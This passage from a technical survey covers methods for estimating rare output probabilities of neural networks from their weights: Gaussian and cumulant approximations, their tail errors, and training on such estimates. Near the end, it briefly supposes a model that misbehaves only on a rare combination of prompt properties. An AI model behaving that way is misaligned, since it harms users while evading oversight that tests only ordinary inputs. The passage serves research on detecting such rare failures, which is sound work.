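For a ReLU whose input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output's mean is $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The covariance between two ReLU outputs has no such closed formula, so the thesis recommends numerical integration, which is manageable in two dimensions.

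A single ReLU unit shows what step 3 loses. If the unit's input is a standard Gaussian, its output is zero half the time and otherwise follows the upper half of the bell curve. The output has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$ and a variance of $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.34$. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives a 25% probability to negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces, and almost no probability to the upper tail.

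| Output exceeds | True probability | Matched Gaussian | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.0031 | 7 times |
| 3 | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 320 times |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 92,000 times |
| 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-15}$ | 180 million times |

The output's upper tail is as wide as the original input's, which has a standard deviation of 1. But the zeros reduce the output's overall standard deviation to 0.58, and the matched Gaussian uses that smaller value everywhere. If the next layer gives the unit a negative weight, the estimate can instead be too high, because the Gaussian allows negative outputs, which the weight turns into large positive contributions that the real unit never produces.

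The Gaussian estimate's error is much smaller when the next layer adds up many units. For example, the sum of 256 independent ReLU units with equal weights exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations with a probability of about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. The Gaussian estimate is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, about five times too low. For a single unit, also at five standard deviations above its mean, the Gaussian estimate is about 1,600 times too low.

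Matching the mean and covariance gives the best Gaussian approximation as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that divergence is an average over typical activations. Xu's post describes a "lethality" feature that could be crucial for predicting catastrophic outputs but nearly useless for describing ordinary ones. The post leaves open which measure of fit would preserve such features.

### Repeated computations and impossible activations

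Xu considers layer-by-layer modeling fundamentally flawed, even with better distributions than Gaussians. One problem is that it discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. Suppose $h(x)$ is a pseudorandom bit, which equals 1 on half of all inputs but depends on $x$ in a way too complicated for the method to track. The network's first layer computes $h(x)$ and passes both $h(x)$ and $x$ to the second layer, which computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two bits match.

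The two bits always match, so the network always outputs 1. But after the first layer, the method can represent the stored bit only as a coin flip unrelated to $x$. When the second layer computes the bit again, the method treats it as another independent coin flip, so it estimates a 0.5 probability of a match.

Errors of a factor of two multiply across comparisons. If a network made 30 such comparisons with different pseudorandom bits and produced the target only when all of them matched, the estimate would be about $10^{-9}$ for an event that always happens. If the target instead required at least one mismatch, the estimate would be almost 1 for an event that never happens. Xu suggests modeling all the layers together, so that the method can detect that both layers compute the same bit and represent it by one coin flip.

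Even then, the other problem would remain. Xu argues that a distribution over activations leads to bad estimates whether it includes or excludes combinations that no input produces. If it includes them, a network that checks its own activations for consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong, because the checks always pass on real inputs but sometimes fail under the fitted distribution.

If the distribution includes only possible combinations of activations, it corresponds to some distribution over real inputs, so it can give an event a positive probability only if some input triggers it. Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs, and a function is equally likely to be 0 on all of them or 1 on exactly one and 0 on the rest. If nobody can feasibly tell which, the sensible estimate for the probability of a 1 is $1/(2N)$. But a method restricted to possible activations would generally have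 to give an estimate of zero, because there is no feasible way to determine whether a triggering input exists.

To avoid this problem, Xu considers tracking summary statistics, such as moments, without requiring that any actual distribution have them. The method could then give sensible estimates without specifying which activations are possible.

### Adding higher cumulants

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple neural networks that alternate between linear layers and a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. Given a particular network with random weights, the method estimates its average output over standard Gaussian inputs without running it on any of them.

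The method tracks cumulants, statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the covariances. Third-order cumulants describe skewness, including the joint skewness of several units. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how the activations depart from a Gaussian.

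The method calculates a linear layer's output cumulants exactly from its input cumulants. At a ReLU, it approximates the function with a series of polynomials suited to a Gaussian with that unit's mean and variance, then uses a shortened formula to calculate the new cumulants. It ignores most cumulants above a chosen order $K$, which was at most 4 in the experiments. The computation grows quickly with $K$, since a layer of 256 units has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, including many duplicates. A compressed representation reduces the computation by a factor proportional to the width.

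Ignoring the higher orders works because, in wide random networks, most cumulants that involve different units shrink as the width grows. Cumulants with repeated units can stay large, so the method handles them separately. The mean squared error then falls in proportion to $1/n^K$ for width $n$. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate handling, the error no longer fell with width.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested ReLU networks. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, they did worse than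 sampling once $K$ reached 4.

Unlike sampling error, the method's error grows with depth. These comparisons also count arithmetic operations, and when measured by running time, the method often does worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that hasn't been seriously optimized.

### Low probabilities in random networks

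To create rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They tested 205 random networks of width 256, using cumulants up to third order and about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

With that many samples, counting becomes unreliable below a probability of about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The cumulant method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around $2 \times 10^{-6}$. It had a lower error than every alternative down to nearly $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and at still lower probabilities no method was much better than guessing zero. The error measure favors underestimates, since a guess of zero has an error of 100% while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 900%.

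One of the alternatives was essentially GLD applied to the threshold's input. It did worse than the cumulant method. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead of from samples made little difference, so most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants.

A standard formula shows how the third cumulant helps. If a variable has skewness $\gamma$, the probability that it lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean is approximately

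$$\Phi(-z) + \frac{\gamma}{6}(z^2 - 1)\,\varphi(z).$$

The sum of 256 ReLU units has a skewness of about 0.10. At five standard deviations, correcting for this skewness raises the estimated tail probability from the Gaussian value of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to $9.0 \times 10^{-7}$, much closer to the true $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. Such corrections become unreliable far into the tail, where even a skewness of −0.05 would make the estimated probability negative.

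Another method also used the third cumulant but measured it on samples. It came second to the method that calculates the cumulant from the weights. With 5,695 samples, the measured skewness typically has a random error of about 0.03. At five standard deviations, that error alone shifts the estimate by about two-thirds of the Gaussian value.

### Trained networks and real inputs

These networks were untrained, with independent random weights and Gaussian inputs, whereas language models have trained weights and read discrete tokens. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the heavy tails that seem to occur in trained transformers suggest that a few low-order cumulants would not be enough. The Alignment Research Center proposes giving the algorithm "advice" about which additional statistics to track, and updating that advice after every training step. But one of its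 researchers acknowledges in a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that the center does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of using structure this way.

Estimation remains difficult for deep networks, even when their weights are random. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators in the same random setting.

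How often features occur together in the inputs also cannot be determined from the weights. A former researcher at the center imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, where each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together with probability $8 \times 10^{-12}$, but people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. The model's weights need not contain that correlation, because it is a fact about people. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests learning the input distribution from samples and using the weights only to calculate how the model responds to those inputs. This would still require extrapolating to rare combinations of features.

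### Training against the estimates

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates as a training objective. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They used means and covariances to estimate the expected squared difference between the two outputs, and ran 256 steps of gradient descent on that estimate. Ordinary training with 36 random inputs per step used a similar amount of computation and worked slightly better, possibly because random sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps, while errors in the calculated estimate may keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

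A classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of inputs is a count, like QLD's estimate, so sampling provides no useful gradient. Developers therefore normally train on cross-entropy, a smooth loss that rewards giving the right answer a high probability. In a thesis on this problem, Gabriel Wu instead estimated accuracy from the weights and trained on that estimate.

The networks had fewer than 100 parameters. Each read a list of $n$ random Gaussian numbers one at a time, using $d$ ReLU units as memory, and had to output the position of the second-largest number. The estimator, Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP), divides the possible inputs into pieces by the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers. At every ReLU, it splits each piece again by the sign of the unit's input, so the network is linear within each resulting piece.

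GMHP approximates the inputs in each piece by a Gaussian and keeps only the 10,000 most probable pieces. For each of these, it estimates how often the right answer has the highest logit, then averages the estimates.

The main experiment covered 16 network sizes, with $n$ between 4 and 8 and $d$ between 3 and 6. For each size, Wu trained five networks on cross-entropy, kept the most accurate one, and trained it further on each of three objectives. The first was GMHP, and the other two were losses computed on about a million random inputs per step. Sigmoid Separation is a smoothed version of accuracy, and Hook loss penalizes the network when the right answer's logit does not exceed the others by a fixed margin.

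| Objective | Networks that improved | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GMHP | 11 of 16 | +0.5 |
| Sigmoid Separation | 14 of 16 | +1.6 |
| Hook loss | 4 of 16 | −2.0 |

GMHP usually improved on cross-entropy, though its effect ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 3.3. Longer training does not explain the gains, because further cross-entropy training made almost no difference in the two networks where Wu checked. But Sigmoid Separation, which uses samples, beat GMHP on 13 of the 16 networks. Calculating the accuracy from the weights therefore offers little advantage on this task once a good smooth approximation to the count is available.

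Inaccurate estimates could still help. On the network with $n = 4$ and $d = 3$, GMHP underestimated the accuracy by many percentage points, but its estimate and the true accuracy rose together during training. The true accuracy rose 2 points, from 43.3% to 45.3%, compared with a gain of 0.7 points from Sigmoid Separation.

Exact accuracy was not always the best training objective either. For $n = 3$, Wu could compute the accuracy exactly using a formula for areas on a sphere. Training on this exact value raised the accuracy of a network with $d = 3$ from 83.8% to 85.4%, but raised that of a network with $d = 2$ by only 0.06 points, from 42.5%. The smaller network often gave every answer a logit of zero, which the accuracy measure treated as partly correct. When Wu changed the objective to count these ties as wrong, the smaller network's accuracy under the original measure rose to 46.2%.

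All of these experiments concern common events, since the 16 networks in the main experiment started with accuracies between 29% and 86%. Applying GMHP to rare outputs would require a different rule for discarding pieces, because the rare output may occur only in the least probable pieces.
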